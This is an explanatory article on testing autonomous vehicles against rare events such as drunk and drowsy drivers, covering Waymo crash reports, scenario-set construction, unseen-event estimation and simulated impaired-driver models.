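# Atypical events in driving as a test of autonomous vehicle safety: drunk drivers, drowsy drivers and other rare situations

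## What counts as an atypical event in driving

In automated vehicle testing, an atypical event is a situation that departs from routine driving and is rare on the road, rare in the vehicle's training data, or both. Automated vehicles handle routine traffic well. Much of the remaining doubt about their safety concerns atypical events such as drunk and drowsy drivers, flooded streets, dead traffic signals, or an officer holding back traffic on an open road.

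If a robotaxi and an oncoming car are each travelling at 30 miles per hour on a two-lane city street, and the car starts to drift over the centre line when they are 80 metres apart, they will meet in three seconds unless one of them brakes or steers. A similar crash happened in Los Angeles early on Sunday 26 July 2026, when a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a robotaxi run by Waymo, the largest operator in the United States. The pedestrian had been pushing a cart across the street, according to Waymo's account in ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo also filed a crash report with the federal government. According to the summary in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the robotaxi was driving itself and both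 of its riders alleged injuries. Neither outlet reported that the other driver was drunk or asleep, and the cause was still under investigation when the news broke.

The robotaxi was driven by an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road and remains the driver, so the car has no automated driving system in this sense. At Level 3 the system drives and the human may look away, but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over, provided it stays within set limits. In the midnight scene, a Level 2 driver has three seconds to act, a Level 3 driver would probably get the request too late, and the passenger of a Level 4 robotaxi has nothing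 to do. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018), a survey of driving hazards, argues that a car with no driver to hand over to needs its own contingency plans, such as slowing down or stopping.

A Level 4 system's operational design domain covers the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer designed it to drive. Cars can stray outside it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a routing error in October 2025 that sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. The permitted area can also shrink. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026 and that the company suspended freeway driving everywhere.

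A conflict is a situation that ends in a collision unless someone brakes or steers. The road user whose surprising action starts it is the initiator, here the drifting driver, and the one who must react is the responder, here the robotaxi. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a test method for conflicts that other road users initiate. The labels show who moved first, not how well the responder reacted, and a sensible reaction may not prevent a collision. Waymo's own account, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes such a case in Atlanta in October 2026. A speeding car hit an SUV at an intersection and continued into a Waymo's lane, where it struck the Waymo even though the Waymo had slowed to a stop.

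### What "edge case" runs together

Engineers and company spokespeople often call such events edge cases. The phrase conflates being rare on the road, being absent from the training data, and being dangerous. An event can have one of these properties without the others. High-visibility vests are common, but a developer that keeps its cars away from construction zones will have few of them in its data. A stop sign that protects crossing fighter jets is rare, but harmless to a car that stops. An oncoming car in one's own lane is dangerous however often it happens. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found four in which an oncoming vehicle had crossed into the Waymo's lane. The fleet probably covered more than 100 million miles in that time, which works out to roughly one such crash per 25 million miles.

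Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses the second property in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it, whether or not people find it unusual. He objects to the common excuse that a robotaxi did something embarrassing because the situation was a rare edge case. Under his definition, anyone who calls a situation an edge case is admitting that the software had no good basis for handling it.

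He treats severity as a separate matter and explains it with a lottery. Someone who learned the Powerball payoffs from a million purchased tickets would almost certainly never see the grand prize, the outcome that matters most. Severe crashes are similar, except that the rare outcome is a large loss. US roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or one in about 84 million miles, according to the *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A large driving log can therefore contain almost none of the events that kill people. The long tail is the very many event types that are each this rare but together carry much of the risk. Estimating how many of these types remain unseen is a separate statistical problem.

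Koopman also claims that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. He acknowledges that some people object, and the objection seems fair. If every mistake counts, testers can apply the label only after a failure and can't use it to decide where to look beforehand. The wrong turn onto US 101 also looks more like an ordinary software fault than a shortage of training examples. An outside tester usually can't inspect a company's training data, but anyone can estimate how rare an event is and how badly it could end. These are good reasons to use the wider term "atypical event", which covers events that are rare on the road as well as those with little training data, and to judge danger separately.

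Koopman distinguishes two ways data can be missing. He draws training data as dots on a chart, with one cluster for dry roads and another for wet ones. An outlier, such as a frozen or flooded road, lies far from both clusters, so the model has nothing to extrapolate from. A gap lies between the clusters, as with a road still damp after rain. There the model may arbitrarily treat the surface as fully dry or fully wet, when it needed an answer in between. Both cases are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so nobody can presume its output is reliable. The usual remedy is to collect more of the missing data.

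A new combination of familiar things is harder. Koopman's example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set contains, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Other clues help, but each can fail: the construction zone may be round a corner, the worker may not be wearing a bright vest, or the map may be out of date. Collecting examples also scales badly, because just 200 familiar elements, taken three at a time, give about 1.3 million combinations. Most would be meaningless or harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones aren't.

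A car that drifts across the centre line at midnight for no visible reason and keeps coming is mostly an unusual combination of familiar elements. The training data contains many cars, centre lines and dark streets, as well as many cars that cross the line to overtake and then go back.

### Four kinds of event

Guo and colleagues sorted hazards into those a car can perceive directly, such as weather, road works, worn lane markings and obstacles, and those it must infer from how people behave. They have no heading for people who direct traffic, whom driverless cars on public streets now have to deal with. With that addition, four kinds cover most atypical events.

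Most conflicts, in the sense above, come from the behaviour of other road users. In May 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive posted a video of an out-of-control car hitting a freeway wall in Los Angeles and stopping in the path of a Waymo. He said the video showed the result of street racing. 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) reported that the Waymo steered round the car. Companies choose which videos to post, so the clip illustrates this kind of event but is weak evidence of how often the cars avoid such crashes.

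Unusual objects can be hard to detect and classify. Guo and colleagues mention lost cargo and fallen trees. Koopman's team found a subtler failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

Atypical road and weather conditions include ice, floods, closed ramps and traffic lights without power. Waymo recalled more than 3,500 vehicles in 2026 after one of its robotaxis entered a flooded road. During a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections.

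People directing traffic are a different kind of event because their instructions override what the road indicates. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 for debris removal. A driverless Waymo tried to pass them, and officers used their vehicles to block it until it stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A car may normally proceed in an open lane, but here it had to stay behind the officers. Companies send some scenes their software cannot interpret to remote assistants, people outside the vehicle who advise it.

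These kinds of events overlap. The Interstate 280 incident began with debris, an object, and then came to involve police authority. Sorting events by kind mainly helps testers avoid a lopsided collection, since a thousand scenarios of cars cutting in would not test how a vehicle responds to a police officer on the freeway.

### Why impaired drivers make a revealing test

An impaired driver is one whose perception, judgement or control is reduced by alcohol, drugs, illness or fatigue. Such drivers may not keep to their lanes or stop at red lights, yet driving in traffic, whether human or automated, depends on assuming that others will do roughly that. Without this assumption, a robotaxi would have to wait at every green light for evidence that the cross traffic was going to stop.

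In the early hours of 18 January 2026 in Tempe, Arizona, a driver ran a red light and hit a car that had a green light, pushing both cars into two Waymos. The driver who had the green light suffered life-threatening injuries, and the only Waymo rider reported no injuries. Police arrested the driver who ran the red light, and the pending charges include aggravated driving under the influence, according to FOX 10's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*.

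Encountering a drunk driver is a foreseeable event. NHTSA counts a driver as alcohol-impaired from a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in nearly every state. In 2024, the latest year with official figures, 11,904 people died in crashes involving at least one such driver, 30 percent of the 39,254 road deaths that year. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) cautions that involvement does not mean that alcohol caused the crash. Most of the dead were the impaired drivers (7,247) or their passengers (1,483). Another 1,858 died in other vehicles, the group that would include a robotaxi's riders, and 1,316 were pedestrians, cyclists and others outside any vehicle.

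In the same NHTSA figures, 60 percent of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes crashed in urban areas, 87 percent on roads other than interstates, 69 percent in the dark and 91 percent in clear or cloudy weather. Among all drivers in fatal crashes, 31 percent were impaired at night, compared with 10 percent by day. Robotaxis work in much the same conditions, on city streets, late in the evening and in decent weather. An operator can suspend service in a storm to keep its cars off flooded roads, but it can't exclude drunk drivers from its operational design domain without giving up night service.

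Almost everyone who studies drowsy driving thinks the official count of deaths is far too low. NHTSA recorded 644 deaths in crashes involving drowsy drivers in 2024, or 1.6 percent of all traffic deaths. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), written for the Governors Highway Safety Association, gives reasons to doubt this figure. Police can test a driver for alcohol after a crash but have no test for sleepiness, and the crash will probably have woken a driver who survives it. Officers did not see the driver beforehand, and states and localities record suspected drowsiness differently.

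Researchers have tried to get around this in two ways. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) built a model from a sample of in-depth crash investigations, applied it to the national data, and estimated that 17.6 percent of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver. Assuming the proportion had not changed, Macek estimates 6,326 deaths in 2023, ten times the official number. The other way is to watch drivers directly. An earlier study for the same foundation used video filmed in volunteers' cars between 2010 and 2013 to examine drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes, and found that about 9 percent of the crashes involved a drowsy driver. Most of the crashes were fairly minor and the footage is old, so the study can't confirm the 17.6 percent estimate for fatal crashes, but its figure is also well above the official share.

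In the video data, drivers were drowsy in about 1.57 percent of ordinary driving, or roughly one driver in 64. The 9 percent found in crashes is nearly six times as high. If the rate for ordinary driving still holds, a robotaxi that meets 300 oncoming cars in an evening passes four or five drowsy drivers, nearly always without incident. Drowsy drivers are common, but they rarely leave the lane just as another car arrives.

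### What impairment looks like from outside

Macek advises police to watch for lane drifting, tailgating and other erratic driving. A drifting car weaves, wandering towards one edge of its lane, correcting, and wandering again. Slow reactions and lapses of attention would be expected to cause late braking and unstable speed, since a driver who notices a queue late must brake hard, and one who stops attending to speed slows down and then speeds up again.

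Wrong-way entry is the most dangerous sign, because it puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic. Shortly before midnight on 30 October 2026, a driver in Victorville, California, entered the opposing lanes and hit another car, injuring the woman driving it. Deputies arrested him on suspicion of driving under the influence, Victor Valley News reported in *Adelanto Man, 33, Arrested On Suspicion Of DUI After Victorville Crash*.

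None of these signs identifies its cause. Macek gives police the same list for alcohol, drugs and lack of sleep, and a driver reading a phone may weave as well. Drowsy drivers differ in that they can wake, which may matter to a responder. Rumble strips, the grooves at the edge of a lane, jolt a tired driver who has begun to drift. A driver who wakes that way may swerve back abruptly, which makes the car's path over the next two seconds harder to predict than if it had kept drifting steadily.

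The amount of warning varies too. A car that weaves for half a minute gives an attentive observer time to drop back, but one that runs a red light may look normal until it fails to slow down. In December 2024 a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Los Angeles when an oncoming SUV ran the signal, hit a crossing car, narrowly missed a pedestrian and struck the Waymo head-on. Waymo described the SUV's path in its report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles but gave no reason for it, and the robotaxi could also observe only the path.

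## Collecting rare events and estimating what is missing

Drunk drivers who cross the centre line are too rare for developers to test a vehicle by waiting for them, so developers build sets of scenarios instead. A scenario describes a road layout, the road users and what each one does, in enough detail for a tester to replay it. In 2022 Kusano and colleagues described how Waymo built such a set before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. They expected the method to keep changing, so their account is now partly out of date, but it covers the whole process from the first list to a check for gaps.

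### Building a scenario set

Testers start with the operational design domain, which determines what they can leave out. Waymo already had a scenario set for the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, where its cars used roundabouts, tunnels and roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. The new domain had no roundabouts, tunnels or speed limits above 30 mph, but light rail tracks crossed some of its intersections. The engineers carried over core scenarios that occur anywhere, such as cars running red lights, and then looked for scenarios that the new streets added.

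Next, Waymo's engineers combine road users and manoeuvres systematically, using a description language they wrote. It covers the type of road user, where it starts and ends up, signs and signals, road features and the manoeuvre. In this language, a drunk driver who drifts over the centre line is a passenger car that starts in the oncoming lane and ends in the robotaxi's lane. The engineers remove combinations that can't produce a conflict, such as an oncoming car turning right while the robotaxi also turns right. They also add conditions that could make it harder to respond, such as steep hills, low sun and objects that block the view. This method is thorough, but it can only produce situations made up of elements that someone thought to include in the language.

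To find such omissions, the engineers compare their list with crashes people have had. Waymo used NHTSA's national databases, which draw on police reports and crash investigations. These show which kinds of crash happen but contain little information about how the vehicles moved beforehand. A report may record that a car crossed the centre line without giving its speed or the moment it began to drift, and a test needs both. Some kinds of crash are also under-reported.

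Naturalistic driving studies, such as the AAA Foundation's video study of drowsy drivers, fill part of this gap. They use cameras and sensors to record months of ordinary driving, including near-crashes that police never hear about. Waymo used a large American study of this kind, along with dashcam footage, to set realistic speeds and accelerations for other road users. But these studies capture few severe crashes, and most crashes in the AAA Foundation's videos were minor. People who agree to be filmed may also be less likely to drive drunk.

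The fleet's logs record the surrounding traffic in detail and come from the streets where the vehicles will operate, but they contain few severe events. Conflicts were so rare in Waymo's data that the engineers searched for conditions likely to lead to one. They found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco, the new domain, as around Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and scooter or skateboard riders passed close and fast 17 times as often. Where the existing set had few relevant scenarios, the engineers wrote new ones, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerving out of a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry.

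Finally, the testers turn each description into many concrete tests by varying speeds, accelerations and whatever blocks the view. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the robotaxi's path, a parked van hiding the driveway or a free lane to swerve into matters far more than whether the road has three lanes or five. Most of Waymo's tests began as sensor recordings from a closed track, where staff drove the other vehicles and mannequins replaced people in the riskier scenes. In simulation, the engineers could then move the other car or speed it up, making the conflict more urgent than anyone would want to stage on the track. They generated the most dangerous scenes entirely by computer. Testing every possible appearance of every object could have made the set hundreds or thousands of times larger, so they covered a broad range of situations instead of every variation.

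The resulting set contained more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, sorted by the type of conflict and the other party involved. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 48 percent of the scenarios, and other vehicles in the rest. Waymo's software passed the test, which compared it with a model of an attentive human driver.

The 13,000 scenarios cover only conflicts that other road users start. They leave out situations such as a flooded street or an officer holding back traffic, for which Waymo relies on other methods. The engineers also did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. If the software avoids a collision in 99 percent of them, that result can't be converted into a crash rate without knowing how often each situation comes up on the road.

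### Checking the set against the road

Waymo checked the coverage of its scenario set against events from road testing. When a test driver took over from the software, engineers could simulate what would have happened if the driver had not. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The set had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25 percent). Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways.

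The set covered most such events, as Kusano and colleagues conclude, but it missed one in four, which is a lot after a systematic search through combinations, crash databases and driving logs. The sample probably leans towards difficult events, since each began with a human deciding to intervene, so the set may have missed a smaller share of all conflicts. Many of the misses were of one kind, so one round of new scenarios could address them together. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events. Measuring the remaining gap would then require new events, because the engineers had fitted the set to the original 419.

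### Mining unlabelled driving data

Waymo's engineers could use test drivers' interventions to find interesting moments. Most recorded driving has no such markers, and nobody can watch all of it. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) tried to find rare events in 100 hours of driving on European roads without human labels.

They cut the recordings into overlapping six-second windows and summarised each with a few features: how much the car's speed changed relative to its top speed in the window, how well it kept its lane, the weather, the road surface, the sharpness of the camera image, and the risk of hitting a vehicle ahead. They then ranked the windows with an algorithm called an isolation forest. If each window is a dot on a chart, the algorithm cuts the chart in two at a random place, cuts the pieces again, and continues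 until every dot stands alone. A dot far from the others usually needs few cuts, while one in the middle of a crowd needs many. Averaged over many rounds of random cuts, this gives a score of

s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts a window needed and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. A window that needs the expected number scores 0.5, and one that separates almost at once scores close to 1.

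The plain version splits the data on one feature at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, sharp drops in speed and snow-covered roads are both fairly common, but the two together are worth examining. Le and colleagues therefore used a "deep" version, which first passes the data through 50 neural networks with random, untrained weights. Each network mixes the features differently, so a single split on the mixed features separates combinations that the plain version would need many splits to isolate.

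The data had no true labels, so the researchers wrote rules for events they expected to be anomalous, such as poor lane keeping in heavy rain. The rules picked out 550 windows, about 2 percent of the data. Of the deep version's 100 highest-scoring windows, 84 were among these 550, compared with 65 for the plain version and 12 for 100 windows chosen at random.

These results are weaker than they look. Le and colleagues describe the 84 as detecting 84 percent of the rule-based anomalies, but 84 out of 550 is 15 percent. The paper also doesn't explain why 100 random windows contained 12 of these anomalies, when a group that makes up 2 percent of the data should contribute about two. The larger problem is that the rules use the same features as the algorithm. Agreement with them shows that the algorithm can rediscover what people already knew to look for, but the purpose of searching without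 labels is to find what they didn't. The 16 top windows outside the rules could be false alarms or the most valuable finds in the data.

Even so, the method could save a lot of work. Watching 100 six-second windows takes ten minutes instead of 100 hours. In one of the extreme windows the researchers reviewed, the car braked suddenly because the vehicle ahead had changed lanes without signalling. A tester looking for impaired drivers would need different features, though, because these mostly describe the recording car and its surroundings. Their collision measure counts a situation as risky only when another vehicle is less than two seconds away and nearly in line with the car, so an oncoming driver who weaves and recovers at a distance would not register.

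### The heavy-tail argument

All of this work assumes that finding events and fixing the software's response to them makes the vehicle safer. How much safer depends on how many kinds of event there are. Koopman (2018) showed this with two invented examples in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, the vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and its developer tests it for a billion miles.

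In one example there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developer sees each type about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other example there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only about 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. Fixing all of these leaves 99 percent of the surprises in place, so the rate improves only from one per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

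The example with 100,000 types is an extreme case of the long tail, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Nobody has shown that dangerous driving events are scattered that evenly, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Some types are clearly much more common than others, and the common ones are worth fixing early. A repair can also help with events nobody has seen yet. A car that learns to make room for a drunk driver drifting across the line should also cope better with one who has fallen asleep or is having a seizure. Koopman accepts in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed events to wider classes will help. Parking and driveway events cluster among Waymo's misses, which suggests that conflicts, at least, are unevenly scattered across types.

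Koopman's argument is strongest against a developer who treats a long list of repairs as evidence of safety in itself. In his more recent essay, he writes that developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough of them for people to accept the risk from the rest. Judging whether they have caught enough requires an estimate of the remaining risk.

### Estimating the unseen share

A tester may know that drivers sometimes enter a freeway the wrong way but not how often, and more driving will narrow the estimate. A tester may also be unaware that some type of event exists at all. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) regard these unknown unknowns as the main reason the long tail is hard to test for. They argue that developers can never rule them out on open roads, and that monitoring vehicles in service is better suited to reducing them than building more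 tolerance into the software.

Simple counting is no help here. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, estimating each type's probability from its share of the log gives all the probability to types already in the log and none to the rest. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a better rule while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type as

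P(new type) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of events logged and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events and 120 types appear only once, the chance that the next event is new is about 12 percent.

We can see why this works by removing each event from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. It doesn't if the type appears only once in the full log, which is true of 120 of the 1,000 events. Each of those 120 would have been new to someone who had seen only the others, so their share of the log estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type.

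The rule also lets us distinguish Koopman's two examples, which we can't do from the number of surprises alone. The figures for types seen once follow from his assumptions if the surprises occur independently.

| After 1 billion test miles | 100 types exist | 100,000 types exist |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises logged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | about 0 | about 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | about 0% | about 99% |
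| Miles per surprise if every type seen is fixed | no known type left | 1.01 million |

A developer can use the estimate as a limit on what repairs will achieve. With 12 percent unseen, perfectly fixing every type in the log would still leave about 12 percent of the original events, though this is a far greater reduction than in the example with 100,000 types.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) estimate how many scenarios a tester must record before a scenario type of a given frequency would almost certainly have appeared. If a type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, the chance of missing it in S independent recordings is (1 − 0.0001)^S, which falls to 1 percent at about 46,000 recordings. Their simulation, which also required every known type to appear, gave 46,561 for an invented highway with 45 known types.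 For a type ten times rarer, the number rose to 512,982.

This gives a clear point at which to stop collecting, but it only limits how common any single missing type could be. A tester could be confident that no type more common than one in 10,000 events is missing and still lack 10,000 types that each occur once in 100,000 events, which together would make up 10 percent of all events. The Good-Turing rule estimates the combined share of all missing types, so it is more useful when rare types may together make up a large share of events.

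### When the estimate fails

The 12 percent depends on how finely the tester sorts events. If every driver who runs a red light counts as one type, few types will appear only once. If the tester separates them by speed, direction, lighting and whether a lorry blocked the view, most events in the same log may be the only one of their type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, observed a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities into 78 types by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. They did not test driving data, but the arithmetic is the same. A tester should therefore fix the list of types before counting, and separate events where the vehicle would need to respond differently.

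Pal and colleagues also extend the idea in two ways that suit driving. The first estimates the share of events whose type has appeared fewer than, say, five times, since one example of a wrong-way driver gives developers little to train or test on. The second weights each type by the harm it could do, because the plain rule counts a shopping trolley in the road and an oncoming drunk driver equally. The unseen 12 percent of events could therefore account for much more or much less than 12 percent of the danger.

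The rule also assumes that events are independent. Logging each dead traffic light during the San Francisco power cut as a separate event would add hundreds to n without adding any types seen once. The estimated unseen share would then fall, even though the developer had learned about only one situation. It would be better to count the power cut once.

Most importantly, the next event has to come from the same mix of events as the log. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), who estimate how often scenarios occur by counting them, similarly assume that the data come from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. This assumption fails when the vehicle enters a new city. More driving around Chandler could not have shown how often pedestrians break out of San Francisco crowds, and a low unseen share in the Chandler log would have been true only of Chandler. Hauer and colleagues warn that their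 own method has the same limit, because more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Extending service from the daytime to the hours when bars close would also change the mix of events, even on the same streets.

A developer entering a new city should therefore start a separate count. Suppose the first 50 unusual events there include 30 types that appear once. The estimate for the new city is then 60 percent, which is rough because the log is short but clearly shows that the developer has much to learn. Adding those events to the 1,000 from the old city would give a combined estimate of at most about 14 percent, hiding the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes comparing the mix of conditions in a scenario set with the mix expected where the vehicle will drive, while allowing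 for uncertainty about the expected mix. A developer could use this comparison before launch to learn that its old log is a poor guide to the new city, but only for conditions it has thought to measure.

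## Simulating drunk, drowsy and erratic drivers

The simplest way to simulate a dangerous driver is to replay a recorded one. The tester takes a log in which a car drifted over the centre line and reruns it with new software controlling the robotaxi. But drivers on fixed paths behave unrealistically, as *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains. They can't respond to anything the new software does. If the robotaxi now brakes where it kept its speed in the log, the recorded car behind drives into it, though a real driver would probably have braked too. Replay can also make the software look safer than it is. A recorded driver who swerved back because the robotaxi honked will swerve back in every replay, whether or not the new software honks.

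If the recorded driver was asleep, a replay is realistic for a few seconds, since a sleeping driver doesn't react to anything. It stops being realistic when the driver wakes or when other cars have to get out of the way. A bigger problem is that few logs show a drowsy driver leaving the lane just in front of a robotaxi, and each covers only one speed, angle and moment. To test other speeds, angles and timings, the tester needs a driver model, which is software that controls a simulated driver's actions moment by moment.

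Wang and colleagues describe several types of driver model. Car-following models simulate how a driver keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane-changing models add overtaking and merging. Cognitive models also simulate how a driver takes in and interprets a scene, so the simulated driver can miss something. Simulating an impaired driver calls for a cognitive model, because much of the danger comes from what the driver fails to notice.

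### Giving a simulated driver realistic faults

A modeller can start with a normal simulated driver and add lane wandering, slow responses, misjudged gaps and lapses of attention. Experiments on alcohol and sleep loss show how large to make some of these faults.

The best data concern wandering, which researchers measure as the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, or roughly how far the car strays from its own average line. *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) combined nine studies with 182 volunteers. Each drove on a real highway once sober and once with a blood alcohol concentration at or just below 0.05 grams per decilitre (g/dL), while an instructor with dual controls sat alongside. In *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability* (Garrisson, Scholey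 and colleagues, 2022), 17 volunteers drank vodka in orange juice before spending an hour in a simulator. The larger dose, 0.85 grams per kilogram of body weight, produced an average blood alcohol concentration of 0.07 g/dL.

In *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving*, Koopmans, Doll and colleagues (2023) kept young men awake for a night and then tested them both in a simulator and on a highway. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, nine people took a reaction test after a normal night and after a night without sleep.

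| Measure | Condition | Without impairment | With impairment | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering, real highway | Alcohol, about 0.05 g/dL | 19.6 cm | 22.1 cm | 182 | Jongen and colleagues |
| Wandering, simulator | Alcohol, 0.07 g/dL | 21.1 cm | 25.2 cm | 17 | Garrisson and colleagues |
| Wandering, real highway | One night without sleep | 21.3 cm | 24.1 cm | 24 | Koopmans and colleagues |
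| Wandering, simulator | One night without sleep | 30.1 cm | 40.3 cm | 24 | Koopmans and colleagues |
| Reaction time, four-choice test | Alcohol, 0.07 g/dL | 397 ms | 423 ms | 16 | Garrisson and colleagues |
| Reaction time, vigilance test | One night without sleep | 225 ms | 280 ms | 9 | *Stationary gaze entropy* |

After the same loss of sleep, the same men wandered 10 cm more in the simulator but only 2.8 cm more on the road. A review, *The effects of sleep loss on young drivers' performance*, reports even larger increases of 17 to 20 cm in half-hour simulated drives. Koopmans and colleagues suggest that people are less vigilant in a simulator because a crash has no consequences. The effect of alcohol also appears larger in simulators. The simulator results in *A neuropsychological instrument measuring age-related cerebral decline in older drivers* imply about 4 cm of extra wandering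 at 0.05 g/dL, compared with 2.5 cm on the highway. Simulators can show which faults appear, but modellers should take the size of those faults from road studies where possible.

The modeller should also create many drunk drivers with different degrees of impairment, because an average one would be a poor model. In Jongen and colleagues' data, 47 percent of drivers wandered at least 2.4 cm more after drinking, while 2 percent improved by that much. An earlier experiment on a closed course found that wandering increased by 4.2 cm at 0.08 g/dL and 5.1 cm at 0.10. Its highest dose was 0.12, so any estimate for drunker drivers is an extrapolation.

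Increased weaving alone rarely puts a car in the oncoming lane. If a car has 90 cm to spare on each side and its lateral position has a standard deviation of 22.1 cm, the lane line is about four standard deviations away. In the city drives in *Effects of alcohol at 0.05% blood alcohol concentration (BAC)*, drivers were worse at lane keeping at 0.05 g/dL than when sober, but they left their lanes no more often. Lane departures became more frequent at 0.10 g/dL.

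The average delays are also small. In Garrisson and colleagues' test, alcohol added 27 milliseconds to reaction times and sleep loss added 54 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car covers about 36 cm in the first delay and about 73 cm in the second. Reactions to a surprise on the road may slow far more than reactions to a coloured circle on a touchpad, but a modeller who simply added these averages to every response would produce a driver barely different from a sober one.

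*Validating lane drifts as a predictive measure* reports the argument that microsleeps and moments of inattention may matter more for crashes than average wandering does, and arithmetic supports it. A microsleep is an episode of sleep lasting 1 to 15 seconds, according to *2020 International brain–computer interface competition*. If a driver falls asleep at 30 mph while the car points two degrees towards the centre line, the car crosses the spare 90 cm before the line in about two seconds. After five seconds, it is 1.4 metres over the line.

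The modeller also has to decide how often lapses begin. One option is to adjust their frequency until the simulated driver leaves the lane as often as real tired drivers do. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, people who had missed a night's sleep left their lanes 5.5 times as often as when rested. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 2.7 to 11.4 times, so the modeller should try several lapse rates.

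The evidence on misjudged gaps is weaker. In *Gap acceptance and risk-taking by young and mature drivers*, Leung and Starmer (2005) tested 32 people in a simulator after a modest dose of alcohol. The alcohol made them slower to detect approaching vehicles but had little effect on their decisions, though drivers made riskier estimates of arrival time when the other vehicle was approaching fast. A modeller could therefore have a drunk driver notice an oncoming robotaxi late without also having the driver accept smaller gaps. But the modeller can't assume that drunk drivers slow down to compensate, because Garrisson and colleagues' volunteers were as confident in their driving at 0.07 g/dL as when sober, and people in *Deterioration of binocular vision after alcohol intake influences driving performance* drove faster after drinking.

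### Deriving rare behaviour from ordinary driving

Sober drivers also do dangerous things occasionally, and few of these appear in recorded data. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, try to derive them from ordinary driving. Their model uses bounded rationality, the idea that people have sensible goals but choose imperfectly. In its basic form, each possible action A has a utility u(A) between −1 and 1, and the driver chooses it with probability

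P(A) = exp(λ·u(A)) / Σ exp(λ·u(B)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions B. The number λ controls how reliably the driver picks the better action. Suppose a driver can cut in with a wide gap, worth 0.5, or a tight one, worth −0.5. With λ at 10, the driver takes the tight gap about once in 22,000 times. At 2 it is 12 percent of the time, and at zero the choice is a coin toss. A negative λ makes the driver prefer the tight gap.

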